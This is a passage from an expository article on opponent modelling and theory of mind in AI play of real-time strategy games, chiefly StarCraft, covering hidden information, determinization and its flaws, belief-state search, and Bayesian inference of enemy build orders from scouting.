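# Theory of mind and opponent modelling in AI play of real-time strategy games

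## The game, the hidden opponent and the claim that AI lacks a model of them

Opponent modelling is the branch of game-playing AI that deals with what the other player has, what they are planning and how they will respond. It is especially hard in real-time strategy (RTS) games, war games in which players gather resources, build and fight at the same time, without turns, and see only part of the map. Much of the research on the genre uses StarCraft, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998, or its 2010 successor, StarCraft II. After AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, some players and commentators argued that StarCraft would be different, because a computer could neither guess what an unseen opponent was doing nor mislead one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two top StarCraft II players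 in December 2018. That result does not establish whether AlphaStar won by modelling its opponents or in some other way.

### One match

Each player begins with a few units and buildings, typically a main base and some workers, on a map that hides the other base from view. The workers collect minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, soldiers and research. Buildings produce units and unlock more advanced buildings and units, so a player who wants an air force has to build the right structures well in advance. According to *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI* (Robertson and Watson, 2014), a match ends when one side has lost all its buildings, though players often concede once they see that they cannot win.

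Each player picks one of three races before the game starts. Terran units are versatile, Protoss units are strong but slow and expensive to make, and Zerg units are cheap, weak and numerous. CNRS News' *AI's Next Move* (2017) compares this to chess in which White and Black have completely different pieces.

Real-time strategy games run without pausing. The original StarCraft advances 24 times a second, leaving 42 milliseconds between states, and a player may command up to 200 units, according to Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*. They put a typical game at 25 minutes, or 36,000 steps. StarCraft II is quicker, and a short match lasts about ten minutes. Players divide the work into "macro", keeping the economy and production running, and "micro", controlling individual units in a fight.

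The game is played under the fog of war, the rule that a player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. The small overview map in the corner of the screen marks where the player last saw an enemy building, but the mark can be minutes out of date. To learn more, the player has to scout, which means using units, time or attention to see what the opponent is doing. *Clear the Fog* (2018), a paper on estimating hidden enemy forces, notes that scouts seldom survive long enough to give a continuous or complete view. The player sees the enemy base for a few seconds, then has to remember and interpret what they saw.

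### Rush, economy, defence

The opening minutes depend on the build order, the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units. Three kinds of opening show why the opponent's choice matters. A rush puts the first resources into soldiers and sends them across the map at once. A greedy economy puts the resources into workers and a second mining base, which leaves the player almost nothing to fight with for a while. Heavy early defence puts them into troops and fortifications that stay at home.

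The rush beats the greedy economy, because the soldiers arrive before the investment has brought a return. The greedy economy beats heavy defence, because the fortifications go unused while the richer player prepares a larger army. Heavy defence beats the rush, because the attack fails and the attacker has given up growth to launch it.

Real play is messier but involves the same trade-offs. Ontañón and colleagues sorted the openings they looked for into eighteen types across the three races, and many combine early pressure with later technology. In one Protoss opening, the player trains basic soldiers from two production buildings, which is the quickest way to apply pressure. In a Terran one, the player takes a second base early and has a weaker army as a result. They also state that StarCraft has no dominant strategy, meaning no opening that is best whatever the other side does.

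A player's best opening depends on their belief about the opponent, which is the probability distribution over the hidden states that fit what they have observed. Suppose they believe the opponent is rushing with probability 0.6, playing a greedy economy with probability 0.3 and defending heavily with probability 0.1. A win in the cycle counts as +1, a loss as −1 and matching openings as 0. The expected value is then 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for a rush, 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 for a greedy economy and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for heavy defence, so defence is the best choice. If a scout then sees signs of a second base and the belief shifts to 0.4 for a rush, 0.5 for a greedy economy and 0.1 for heavy defence, a rush becomes the best choice, with an expected value of 0.4, and defence falls to −0.1.

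The player also has to guess early, because different armies need different buildings. A player who discovers the mistake only when an unexpected army appears has no time left to replace the buildings.

### What counts as modelling an opponent

StarCraft is a game of imperfect information because players cannot see everything that has happened so far. In chess and Go, which are games of perfect information, both players see the whole position and every move that led to it.

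A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns what a player has observed into actions. Every player has one, but it need not include any guess about the opponent. An example of a policy without such a guess is "train soldiers from two buildings and attack as soon as there are eight".

An opponent model is any component or learned representation that predicts an opponent's hidden state, plans or actions. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define a model as a function that takes some part of the history of play and returns a prediction about the other agent. The history is H = ⟨o¹, …, oᵗ⟩, where each o is what the modelling agent observed at one moment. The prediction might be the probability P(a | H) that the other agent takes action a next, its current goal, or a label such as "aggressive". Classic chess programs played without an opponent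 model, using the minimax principle to choose the move that does best against the strongest possible reply, whoever the opponent was. Albrecht and Stone assume that the modelling agent has some means of identifying the other agent's actions. This assumption fits StarCraft poorly because fog of war hides most of those actions. They list reconstructing a policy from partial observations among the field's open problems.

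Theory of mind is a narrower term, meaning an opponent model that attributes beliefs and goals to the opponent, including beliefs about the player doing the modelling. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) takes the concept from psychology, where it means the ability to attribute mental states to others, and says that AI researchers had built partial versions without ever defining it formally. Cuzzolin requires a system to explain behaviour as well as predict it, so extrapolating someone's path is not enough without an account of why they are taking it. Ontañón and colleagues found that Skynet, a leading StarCraft program (or "bot") of 2011 and 2012, used the same opening in every game except those against Terran. A table of those openings would predict Skynet's next one very well, but it would fail Cuzzolin's test because it attributes no beliefs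 or goals to Skynet.

In a match, "reading the opponent" covers three different tasks. Imagine a scout that sees two production buildings and no second base, then dies.

- Inferring what the opponent has means working out what stood in the part of the base that the scout never reached, and how many soldiers exist by now.
- Forecasting what they will build means deciding whether two production buildings are the start of a rush or a step towards something slower. Researchers usually call this plan recognition.
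- Predicting how they will react to you means asking what they have seen of your own base, what they make of it, and what they will change in response.

Better scouting helps most with what the opponent has. Ontañón and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the unseen map, which good scouting can reduce, from uncertainty about what an adversary will do, for which a player can only build a sensible model. Predicting the opponent's reactions involves theory of mind, because they depend on what the opponent believes. Slashdot user Solandri, replying to a post by braindrainbahrain (2016), *AIs vs Humans*, described how strong players use this. They begin a building while the enemy scout is watching, then destroy it and put up a different one once the scout has gone. To do this, a player has to keep track of how much of their own base the opponent has seen. In the cycle above, a player who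 shows the scout heavy defences encourages the opponent to build a greedy economy, and can benefit from preparing a rush.

Doing well at one of these things is weak evidence of doing well at the others. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measured them separately in a much simpler game, two-choice hide-and-seek, which language models played against simulated opponents whose beliefs and action probabilities the researchers knew exactly. Training on past games improved one small model's results in both roles against an opponent from its training. But on six recorded histories, the trained model's forecasts of the opponent's next action were worse than a constant forecast of 50 per cent (mean squared error 0.131 against 0.052). The sample is small, but it is enough to show that play can improve without better forecasts.

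### Where the claim came from

Long before the press took an interest, Michael Buro's 2003 call for RTS research listed "opponent modeling and learning" among six challenges. Ten years later Ontañón and colleagues still considered adaptation to the opponent's strategy unsolved, citing the annual AIIDE competition, in which StarCraft bots play each other. No bot could observe an opponent and work out a counter-plan from scratch, and the top three did not adapt their openings to the particular opponent at all. Bots also ranked far below human players on iCCup, a ladder that grades players from E up to A+ and a top "Olympic" rank. The best bots were between D and D+, average amateurs between C+ and B, and professionals usually between A− and A+.

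These results support the claim less than they appear to. Bots with fixed openings were winning the competitions, and a newcomer could top the rankings with a single hard-coded strategy that nobody else had prepared for. The bots did not adapt, but the same survey also lists large-scale planning, learning from experience and combining separate modules into one player as open problems. Robertson and Watson attributed experienced humans' wins over the best programs to five abilities, only one of which was recognising plans: "to abstract, reason, learn, plan, and recognize plans".

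The popular version of the claim dates from the weeks around AlphaGo's victory. Ben Weber, who had started the AIIDE competition in 2010, wrote the clearest technical statement of it while the Go match was still running. In *DeepMind Challenges for StarCraft*, Weber (2016) argued that an expert program "needs to be able to predict what build order the opponent is pursuing" and where the opponent is likely to strike. Weber listed other obstacles too, including the number of possible actions, the speed of play and the difficulty of running simulations of a closed-source game.

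Lim Yo-Hwan, one of the most celebrated professional players, told the Korean agency Yonhap that situational strategy mattered far more in StarCraft than in Go, "so it's an area where AI cannot catch up", in the translation that Kotaku Australia printed. In an April article for the Wall Street Journal, *Computers That Crush Humans at Games Might Have Met Their Match*, Cheng (2016) quoted the professional Eugene Kim: "In order for a computer to win, it needs to learn how to lie." Cho Man-soo of the Korea e-Sports Association described the game as "all about bluffing". David Churchill, a computer scientist who by then ran the AIIDE competition, disagreed. He said that a bluff is one more possible strategy to a program, which will use it if that is the way to win, with "no machismo behind it".

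The belief that AI lacked a model of its opponent lasted until AlphaStar's first matches. In 2017 Byun Hyun Woo, the reigning StarCraft II world champion, told MIT Technology Review in *StarCraft Pros Are Ready to Battle AI* that AI would not beat a professional, "at least not in my lifetime". He planned to keep the program's scouts out of his base and to abandon any construction they managed to see. WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017) said that a StarCraft player needs a "mental model" to predict what opponents may be planning. As late as November 2018, *Clear the Fog* described deducing a strategy from limited information as easy for experienced humans but still hard for programs. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 saw an even chance of AI winning at StarCraft by about 2023, a more moderate forecast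 than the players' but still too late.

Few technical commentators treated the hidden opponent as the only obstacle. CNRS News called the number of options the main challenge, with some 22,500 positions open to each of up to 200 units. Vinyals (2016), in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, announced a project that aimed eventually to play directly from screen pixels, and called for memory, long-range planning and the capacity to adapt plans to new information. Programs at the time failed at tasks more basic than bluffing. Cheng reported that bots executed standard manoeuvres worse than humans did, and that some moved their units back and forth because the algorithm could not settle on a strategy. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that DeepMind's own first learning agent did not win a single full game against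 the easiest built-in opponent. We cannot infer from such basic failures whether opponent modelling is what separates these programs from a champion.

Four competing answers to the claim that AI lacks a model of its opponent were already circulating in 2016. Weber held that an expert program must explicitly predict the opponent's build order and attacks. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *After Go, what games should be next for DeepMind?* expected self-play, in which an agent learns by playing copies of itself, to make the program "internalize" the strategies in circulation, so that a model of opponents would form without anyone designing it. Another contributor pointed to the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In an evenly balanced two-player game, such a policy at least breaks even on average against anyone, so it needs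 no model of the particular opponent. Others thought the real bottleneck was exploring a vast space of actions, learning from a win or loss that comes thousands of steps after the decisions behind it, or speed of control, which the retired professional Lee Jaedong thought could be enough to beat a human.

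## Why a hidden opponent is harder to plan against than a visible board

### Searching a visible board

A chess program starts with complete information about the position. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It scores the position at the end of each line with an evaluation function, which estimates who is winning. It then works backwards using minimax, keeping the best score for itself on its own turns and the worst on the opponent's. Suppose the possible replies to move A leave the program with a 70 or 40 per cent chance of winning, and those to move B leave it with 55 or 50. Minimax values A at 40 and B at 50, so the program plays B.

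A program can safely assume that its opponent will choose the best reply, because any other reply leaves the program at least as well off. Move A would do better against an opponent certain to blunder, but the program's chosen move guarantees at least 50 per cent against anyone.

Go has far more moves and positions than chess, and minimax never produced a strong Go player. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) traces the methods that replaced it. Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree from simulated games, adding one new position at a time. AlphaGo combined this with neural networks that propose moves and estimate the winner. Both kinds of search rely on the fact that, in visible games, a position's value depends only on the position. If two games reach the same board by different routes, the best move is the same in both (apart from details such as castling rights),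 so the program can ignore the earlier moves.

A chess program can predict its opponent's moves from the board, which both sides see in full. Unlike a StarCraft program, it does not have to consider what the opponent has noticed or suspects. Studying a particular opponent's habits may help it win more games against weak players, but it can beat everyone without doing so.

Fog of War chess is a good test of why a hidden opponent is harder to plan against, because it hides the enemy pieces and changes little else. Each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, built a program for it called Obscuro. In one of its games, White's unprotected bishop captured on a square that Black was defending. In ordinary chess Black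 would have taken the bishop, but here the bluff worked because Black could not see where White's queen stood, and recapturing risked losing Black's own queen. Zhang and Sandholm add that a player whose moves are fully predictable gives the hidden information away, since the opponent "would essentially be playing regular chess". They could still use Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, to evaluate positions, but they had to replace the search.

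### One view, many positions

An information set is the set of all game histories that a player cannot tell apart, given what they have observed. In chess it always has one member. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with dice. Two players roll two dice each, and each shows one die and hides the other. A player knows three of the four dice, so their information set has six members. For an onlooker who sees only the two public dice, there are 36 possibilities.

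Real games have much larger sets of possible positions. In a sample of 1,000 games, Obscuro had an average of 17,264 to consider, and Zhang and Sandholm show that the number can reach a billion. It can also rise from hundreds to millions and fall back within a few moves. In an RTS game the set often grows as play goes on, because a player who loses units also loses sight of the map around them.

A program could hold a belief over the information set and search from there. The trouble is that the positions no longer have fixed values. Brown and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gains two points, and the loser loses two, whenever either player chooses scissors. All other wins are worth one point. The best policy is to play rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Against that mixture every reply averages zero:

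- Rock scores −0.4 against paper and +0.4 against scissors.
- Paper scores +0.4 against rock and −0.4 against scissors.
- Scissors scores −0.8 against rock and +0.8 against paper.

A first player who uses chess-style search, looking one move ahead, finds that all three choices have a value of zero, and so has no reason to prefer the 40-40-20 mixture to playing rock every time. But if the player always chooses rock, the opponent will always choose paper, and the player will lose a point per game. The value of rock therefore depends on how often the player chooses it. The cycle of rush, greedy economy and heavy defence has the same structure. A rush is worth more from a player who seldom rushes, because the opponent is less likely to have prepared for it.

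### Guessing the hidden state

The most common shortcut is determinization. The program picks a hidden state that fits its observations and searches as though that state were visible. It then repeats this for other guesses and combines the results. The following example shows what can go wrong.

A player believes the opponent is equally likely to be building an air army or a ground army, and must choose an army to meet it. The numbers are the player's percentage chances of winning.

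| Player's army | Against air | Against ground | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-air | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Anti-ground | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Hedge | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The hedge is the best choice for a player who cannot find out more, but a program that solves each world separately and picks the action that is best in the most worlds will never choose it. The best army is anti-air in the air world and anti-ground in the ground world, so the hedge is best in neither. The search reports an expected win rate of 90 per cent because in each world it finds an army that wins 90 per cent of the time. In play, the program must commit to one specialised army without knowing which world it is in. It chooses the wrong army half the time, so its actual win rate is 60 per cent.

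Averaging each army's score over the two worlds instead of voting, as in the last column of the table, corrects the error in this simple version. But the error returns if the specialised choice comes one step later. Suppose the hedge needs two kinds of production building and has to begin now, while a player who waits can choose anti-air or anti-ground in a minute. In each guessed world, waiting leads to the correct specialised army and scores 90, so waiting averages 90 and the hedge averages 65. The program therefore waits, but it has no new information when it reaches the choice, and it wins 60 per cent of games.

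In this error, called strategy fusion, the search merges plans for different worlds into one that the player could follow only by knowing which world is real. Frank and Basin studied such searches in the card game bridge in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996), and their critique of determinization became the standard one. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues stress in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (2010) that the error remains however many worlds the program samples, since a larger sample only improves the estimate of the wrong quantity.

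A determinizing search also fails to value scouting. If sending a scout lowers the win rate by 5 percentage points but reveals the enemy army for certain, the player can build the right counter and win 85 per cent of games, well above the hedge's 65. Scouting is therefore better unless the player is already more than about 92 per cent sure of the enemy army. If the scout is unreliable, returning with the answer with probability s, and the player hedges when it does not, the win rate is 90s + 65(1 − s) − 5, which still exceeds 65 when s is above 0.2. The search misses this benefit because the enemy army is already visible inside each guessed world, so scouting there lowers the win rate by 5 points and reveals nothing.

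The second error Frank and Basin identify, non-locality, comes from ignoring how the opponent reached the present position. Long and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which one player can win at once in world 1 but not in world 2. If that player passes up the win, the other player can conclude that they are in world 2. Determinization still treats both worlds as possible and chooses between them at random. In StarCraft, an opponent with a ground army big enough to win would probably have attacked by now, so the lack of an attack is evidence that the opponent has no such army.

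That kind of inference requires an assumption about the opponent's policy. Suppose a scout sees an aircraft factory in 80 per cent of games against air players and 20 per cent of games against ground players. Starting from even odds, seeing the factory raises the probability of an air army to 0.8, and anti-air then wins 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent of games. Now suppose ground players have learned to build the factory as a decoy, so that scouts see it in 80 per cent of those games too. Seeing it now leaves the odds even, and the hedge is best again. A player who still trusts the old figures builds anti-air and wins 60 per cent of games. The decoy is worth building only if the ground player expects it to fool the opponent.

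### Determinization in a StarCraft bot

Determinization has often played well despite its faults. The bridge program GIB adopted it in 1998 and by 2001 was roughly as strong as human experts. Long and colleagues compared it with a near-optimal solution for the last three tricks of the German card game Skat. They estimated that it loses about 11 tournament points over a typical 180-deal event, in which luck alone moves scores by hundreds. They also built thousands of small artificial games to find out when the method fails. It did worst when the last few moves could still change the result. It is better suited to games in which hidden information comes out quickly, as it does when players lay cards on the table.

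In *Single Believe State Generation for Handling Partial Observability with MCTS in StarCraft*, Uriarte and Ontañón (2017) tried an extreme form of the method that used only one guessed state. Their earlier measurements on a simplified RTS game had given them reason to expect the method to work poorly. The last moves seldom changed the winner, which favoured the method, but two other findings counted against it: neither side had a built-in advantage, and players uncovered hidden information slowly or even lost it.

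The guess came from a procedure called Perfect Memory:

1. Record every enemy unit seen so far, with its last known position.
2. If that position comes back into view and the unit has gone, move it to the nearest place the player cannot see.
3. If the enemy has a unit that requires a certain building, add the building to the guess, even if no scout has seen it.

They put this into a bot called Nova, where Monte Carlo tree search directed the army and fixed rules handled everything else. To keep the search manageable, they divided the map into regions and gave one order to all units of the same type in a region. The bot searched every 400 frames, or about 17 seconds of play, and each simulation covered up to two minutes of game time.

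Uriarte and Ontañón tested three versions of the bot in 100 games each against StarCraft's built-in AI. One saw the whole map, one searched using only what was in view, and one used Perfect Memory. The version limited to what was in view lost most of its games. The Perfect Memory version lost none, drew a few because it could not find the last enemy units, and won about as often as the version that saw the whole map. The remaining differences were not statistically significant.

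This is good evidence that a crude guess can be enough to direct an army, but the experiment avoided the situations in which strategy fusion does most harm. The search did not choose what to build, so it never had to decide between anti-air, anti-ground and a hedge. The map had only two starting positions, so the bot's own position revealed where the enemy base was. The opponent, the game's built-in AI, was scripted and undemanding. Uriarte and Ontañón acknowledge that their bot would not scout to resolve an ambiguity, and that making it do so would mean giving up determinization.

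Others have tried to reduce the error. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) delays the point at which the search treats hidden information as known. In the army example, a long enough delay would make the program choose between anti-air and anti-ground while still uncertain, and the advantage of the hedge would then show up in the search. The method brought clear gains in games where strategy fusion matters most. Determinization also remains in use because it is practical. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a digital card game, notes that a program that samples a few hidden states can operate where a theoretically sound search cannot, because it does not have to list them all.

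### Searching over beliefs

The sound solution is to search over beliefs instead of positions. Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a card game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In the altered version, neither player looks at their card. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card. A referee, who can see the card, then picks an action at random using the probabilities announced for that card. Both players hear the announcement and see the action, so they can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each player is to hold each card.

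The two games are strategically the same, but the second has no private information. Each position in it is a public belief state, which combines the observations both players share with a probability distribution over each player's possible private information. In the card game, these distributions contain 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. A public belief state has a definite value when both sides play optimally from it, so a program can learn an evaluation function and look ahead, much as in chess.

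The search also has to cover situations the player knows are false. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) gives the example of a poker player who holds two kings. If the player searches only the cases with two kings, the simulated opponent will respond as though it knew about the kings. The player also has to search the other hands they might have held, because the real opponent must allow for those hands. Likewise, a StarCraft player with a secret air force should plan against an opponent who thinks there may be no air force.

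Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, used this method to beat Dong Kim, a leading professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, over 7,500 hands. Schmid and colleagues' Student of Games applied one algorithm to chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive who is mostly out of sight. In Scotland Yard, it won 55 per cent of games against PimBot, the best existing program, using 400 simulations per search to PimBot's ten million. PimBot uses determinization, and it did no better with ten million simulations than with one million, as one would expect if its errors did not come from having too few samples. On a visible board, however, the general algorithm was much weaker than a specialized one. In Go, Student of Games won only 2 of 400 games against a version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

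Neither program studies the individual it is playing. Each calculates its beliefs from the policies that its own search produces for both sides, so it reasons about what an opponent could know without predicting a particular person's habits. (Randomised equilibrium play of this kind protects a player from being read.)

### Why the method does not carry over to StarCraft

ReBeL and Student of Games have to list every piece of private information that each player might have in a given public state. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands and about 1.6 million combinations of two hands. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the board game Stratego, whose players can secretly arrange their 40 pieces in more than 10³³ ways. An RTS game soon reaches such numbers. If a map is divided into 100 regions, twenty identical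 soldiers can occupy them in about 2.5 × 10²² ways, before counting other unit types, damage, buildings or research.

StarCraft players also share little information. Poker players see every bet, but most actions in StarCraft take place out of the opponent's sight, and a player often cannot tell whether the opponent has seen something. This makes it very difficult to work out what both sides know, and know that the other knows. Zhang and Sandholm give two Fog of War chess positions, only two moves into the game, that look unrelated but are linked by nine steps of "I think that you think". A search built on common knowledge would have to include both, and the full set of linked positions can reach 10¹⁸.

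Several recent programs avoid searching every possibility. Obscuro keeps all the positions that fit its observations but reasons about a random sample of a few hundred at a time. It also drops positions that matter only at high levels of "I think that you think". This gives up the theoretical guarantee, but Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human. Sokota and colleagues' Stratego program, Ataraxos, trains a neural network to generate likely arrangements of the enemy pieces and searches from those. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Kubíček and Lisý's program learns to group similar information sets, which limits how many the search has to handle.

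A large amount of hidden information is therefore no longer enough to prevent search, and in an RTS game, learned estimates of hidden units could replace the arrangements that Ataraxos generates. But Obscuro and Ataraxos play turn-based games, and Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems with a fast and accurate simulator. Their Stratego simulator runs millions of steps a second.

### Difficulties that would remain without the fog

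Even if StarCraft players could see the whole map, they would still lack some information, because both sides act at the same time. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) count simultaneous moves as a second source of imperfect information, alongside the fog of war. Each player has to choose without seeing the other's current choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. Generals.io is a much simpler war game on a grid, with half-second turns and a public scoreboard that shows the size of each side's army and territory. Their agent reached superhuman play there with a trained network that chooses moves directly, so the obstacles to search need not prevent strong play by other means.

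Real-time play also limits how long a program can plan. The paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) gives the game's update rate as 16 or 22.4 times a second, close to the original's 24. Obscuro had five seconds per move in most of its tests, and extra time made it stronger. With an eighth of a second per move, it scored 56 per cent against a copy of itself with half that time. A StarCraft program can also think for five seconds, but the enemy army will have moved by then.

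Real-time strategy games also have far more possible actions than board games. A chess player has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 180. Uriarte and Ontañón cite an estimate of 10⁵⁰ or more for StarCraft, which counts every combination of orders a player could give to all their units at once. Vinyals and colleagues arrive at about 10⁸ for StarCraft II because they count single mouse-and-keyboard commands. Planning is not much easier with the smaller number, since a player needs many commands to carry out a single action in the larger count. Looking two moves ahead means examining about 1,200 lines in chess, but 10¹⁰⁰ in a game with 10⁵⁰ options on each side.

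Finally, a build choice can take many minutes to show its effect. Obscuro looked about eleven moves ahead on average, counting both sides' moves, in games that lasted about 117. Eleven steps of the original StarCraft take less than half a second, which is too short to train a single soldier. A search has to reach much further to show whether an early factory was a mistake, which is possible only by simplifying the game, as Uriarte and Ontañón did with their regions and grouped units. The simplified game has to keep the details that made the choice matter. If it merges air and ground units into one "army", the search cannot show that the player needed anti-air.

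## Inferring what the opponent has and what they will build next

To predict an opponent's build in StarCraft, developers usually train a model on replays labelled with the openings the players chose. A replay is a file from which the game can re-run a finished match. In a new match, the game-playing program's scouts see part of the enemy base, the model turns what they saw into probabilities over build orders, and the program picks a counter. Replays suit this purpose because researchers can run the same match with the fog of war on or off and compare what a player saw with what was there.

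Researchers did most of this work on the original StarCraft between 2009 and 2018, so most of the figures below are early results. Later work has mainly added better estimates of how many units the fog of war hides and training methods that reward useful scouting.

### Updating a belief from what a scout sees

Suppose a player starts by believing that the opponent has a 30 per cent chance of rushing, a 50 per cent chance of expanding early to a second base, and a 20 per cent chance of using hidden technology, meaning an advanced building placed out of sight to surprise the player. A program could base these starting probabilities, or priors, on how often each build appears in replays.

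A scout then reaches the enemy base and sees no second base. The player needs the likelihood of that sighting under each build. The scout would see no second base 90 per cent of the time if the opponent is rushing, 80 per cent if the opponent is hiding technology, and 10 per cent if the opponent is expanding, since the scout might arrive too early or look in the wrong place. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to one. When the scout then sees heavy gas mining, the player repeats the calculation.

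| | Rush | Expansion | Hidden technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Likelihood of seeing no second base | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Belief after the first sighting | 56% | 10% | 33% |
| Likelihood of seeing heavy gas mining | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Product of all three | 0.054 | 0.025 | 0.144 |
| Belief after both sightings | 24% | 11% | 65% |

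The first sighting makes a rush the most likely build. After the second, a build aimed at advanced units or research is more likely, because these need gas, while a rush needs mostly minerals.

Which build to prepare for depends on how likely each one is and how often an unprepared player loses to it. Suppose the opponent has a 24 per cent chance of rushing and a 65 per cent chance of hiding technology, and the player can fully prepare for just one of them. If an unprepared player loses 95 per cent of games against the rush and 30 per cent against the hidden technology, ignoring the rush would lose about 23 per cent of all games (0.24 × 0.95), and ignoring the technology 19.5 per cent (0.65 × 0.30). Preparing for the rush is slightly better, even though the rush is much less likely.

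The calculation also assumes that the two sightings are independent once the build is known. If players with only one base tend to mine more gas whatever their plan, the update partly counts the same evidence twice, and the final 65 per cent is too high.

### Recognising an opening

The likelihoods in the example are invented. *A Data Mining Approach to Strategy Prediction* (Weber and Mateas, 2009) showed how to learn such patterns from expert play. Weber and Mateas downloaded 5,493 replays of professionals and top amateurs from two fan sites, and reduced each player's game to a list of the times when the player first produced each type of unit, building or upgrade. A Protoss list had 56 entries, with a zero for anything not yet built.

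Hand-written rules then gave each game one of six labels for the player's race, according to which advanced building came first. A Protoss player whose first advanced building was a Stargate, which produces aircraft, got the label "Fast Air". To test prediction at five minutes, Weber and Mateas set every later entry to zero and used standard machine-learning algorithms to predict the label.

The best algorithm at five minutes had a precision of 69 per cent, and a different one reached 91 per cent at ten minutes. For the first eight minutes, the algorithms also did better than the labelling rules, which work only once the telltale building exists. Results at five minutes ranged from 49 per cent in games between two Protoss players to 91 per cent for Terran players facing Zerg. Some high scores are less impressive than they look, such as the best result for Zerg against Zerg, 84 per cent, because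 players use a single strategy in over 70 per cent of those games.

Weber and Mateas also predicted when players would take particular actions. Their best method could usually predict to within 40 seconds when a Zerg player would upgrade the main building to unlock better units. Its predictions for the speed upgrade for Zerglings, the basic Zerg soldier, were off by three and a half minutes on average. Players usually buy that upgrade in response to an aggressive opponent, so its timing depends on what the opponent does.

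All these figures assume that the program knows when the opponent built everything. Weber and Mateas imitated the fog of war by deleting entries at random, and precision fell steadily as they deleted more. But real fog does not hide things at random, so Cho, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Investigation of the Effect of "Fog of War"*, wrote a tool that re-ran replays and recorded only what each player had seen. They applied it to 369 games between high-ranking Protoss players, which they sorted into three openings, each of which beats one of the other two and loses to the other.

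With the fog of war off, the best algorithm tested identified the opening 68 per cent of the time at 250 seconds and 91 per cent at 500 seconds. With the fog on, the figures were 56 and 67 per cent. Always guessing the most common opening would have been right 48 per cent of the time, so at 500 seconds the fog removed more than half of the algorithm's advantage over that guess.

### Reconstructing what the scout missed

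A label such as "Fast Air" leaves out much of what a player needs to know. Synnaeve and Bessière (2011), in *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft*, instead estimated the opponent's "build tree", the full set of buildings constructed so far. They needed no labels, because the build trees came straight from the replays. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of build tree B, given the time t and the buildings o that the player has seen, is

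P(B | t, o) ∝ P(t | B) × P(B) × C(B, o)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the program still has to divide by the total, as in the worked example. The three terms are:

- P(t | B), a bell curve learned from replays, which gives how typical it is to have exactly these buildings at time t.
- P(B), the prior, which Synnaeve and Bessière set equal for all build trees.
- C(B, o), which is 1 if B contains every building the player has seen and 0 if it does not.

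Suppose a scout sees a Gateway, which trains basic Protoss soldiers, three minutes into the game. The last term eliminates every build tree without a Gateway. The bell curves then rank the rest, and a tree with only two buildings scores badly because most players have more by then. If the priors are equal, the ranking of the trees that fit the sightings depends only on the time.

Synnaeve and Bessière trained their model on nine-tenths of 8,806 replays of skilled players and tested it on the rest. They measured error by counting the buildings that were in either the predicted tree or the real one, but not both. With no sightings removed, the most probable tree was wrong by 0.54 buildings on average. When they deleted 80 per cent of sightings at random, the error rose only to 1.13. Removing sightings reduced forecasting accuracy much more. The model's single best guess stayed within one building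 of the truth for 1.2 buildings ahead with full sightings, but for only 0.16 with 80 per cent missing.

The formula has a significant gap, however, because C depends only on the buildings the player has seen. Failing to see a building never changes the probabilities, so the first update in the worked example, where the scout finds no second base, would have no effect.

*Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (Hostetler, Dereszynski and colleagues, 2012) models the scouting as well as the opponent's strategy. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that the program updates at regular intervals, here every 30 seconds. The model assumes that the opponent moves between 30 hidden strategy states, each with its own rates of producing different units. What the player sees depends on how many units exist and on scouting effort, defined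 as the share of the enemy's main base and most likely second base that came into view. If a player has looked at most of the base and seen no factory, there is probably no factory, but failing to see one in a brief glance is only weak evidence.

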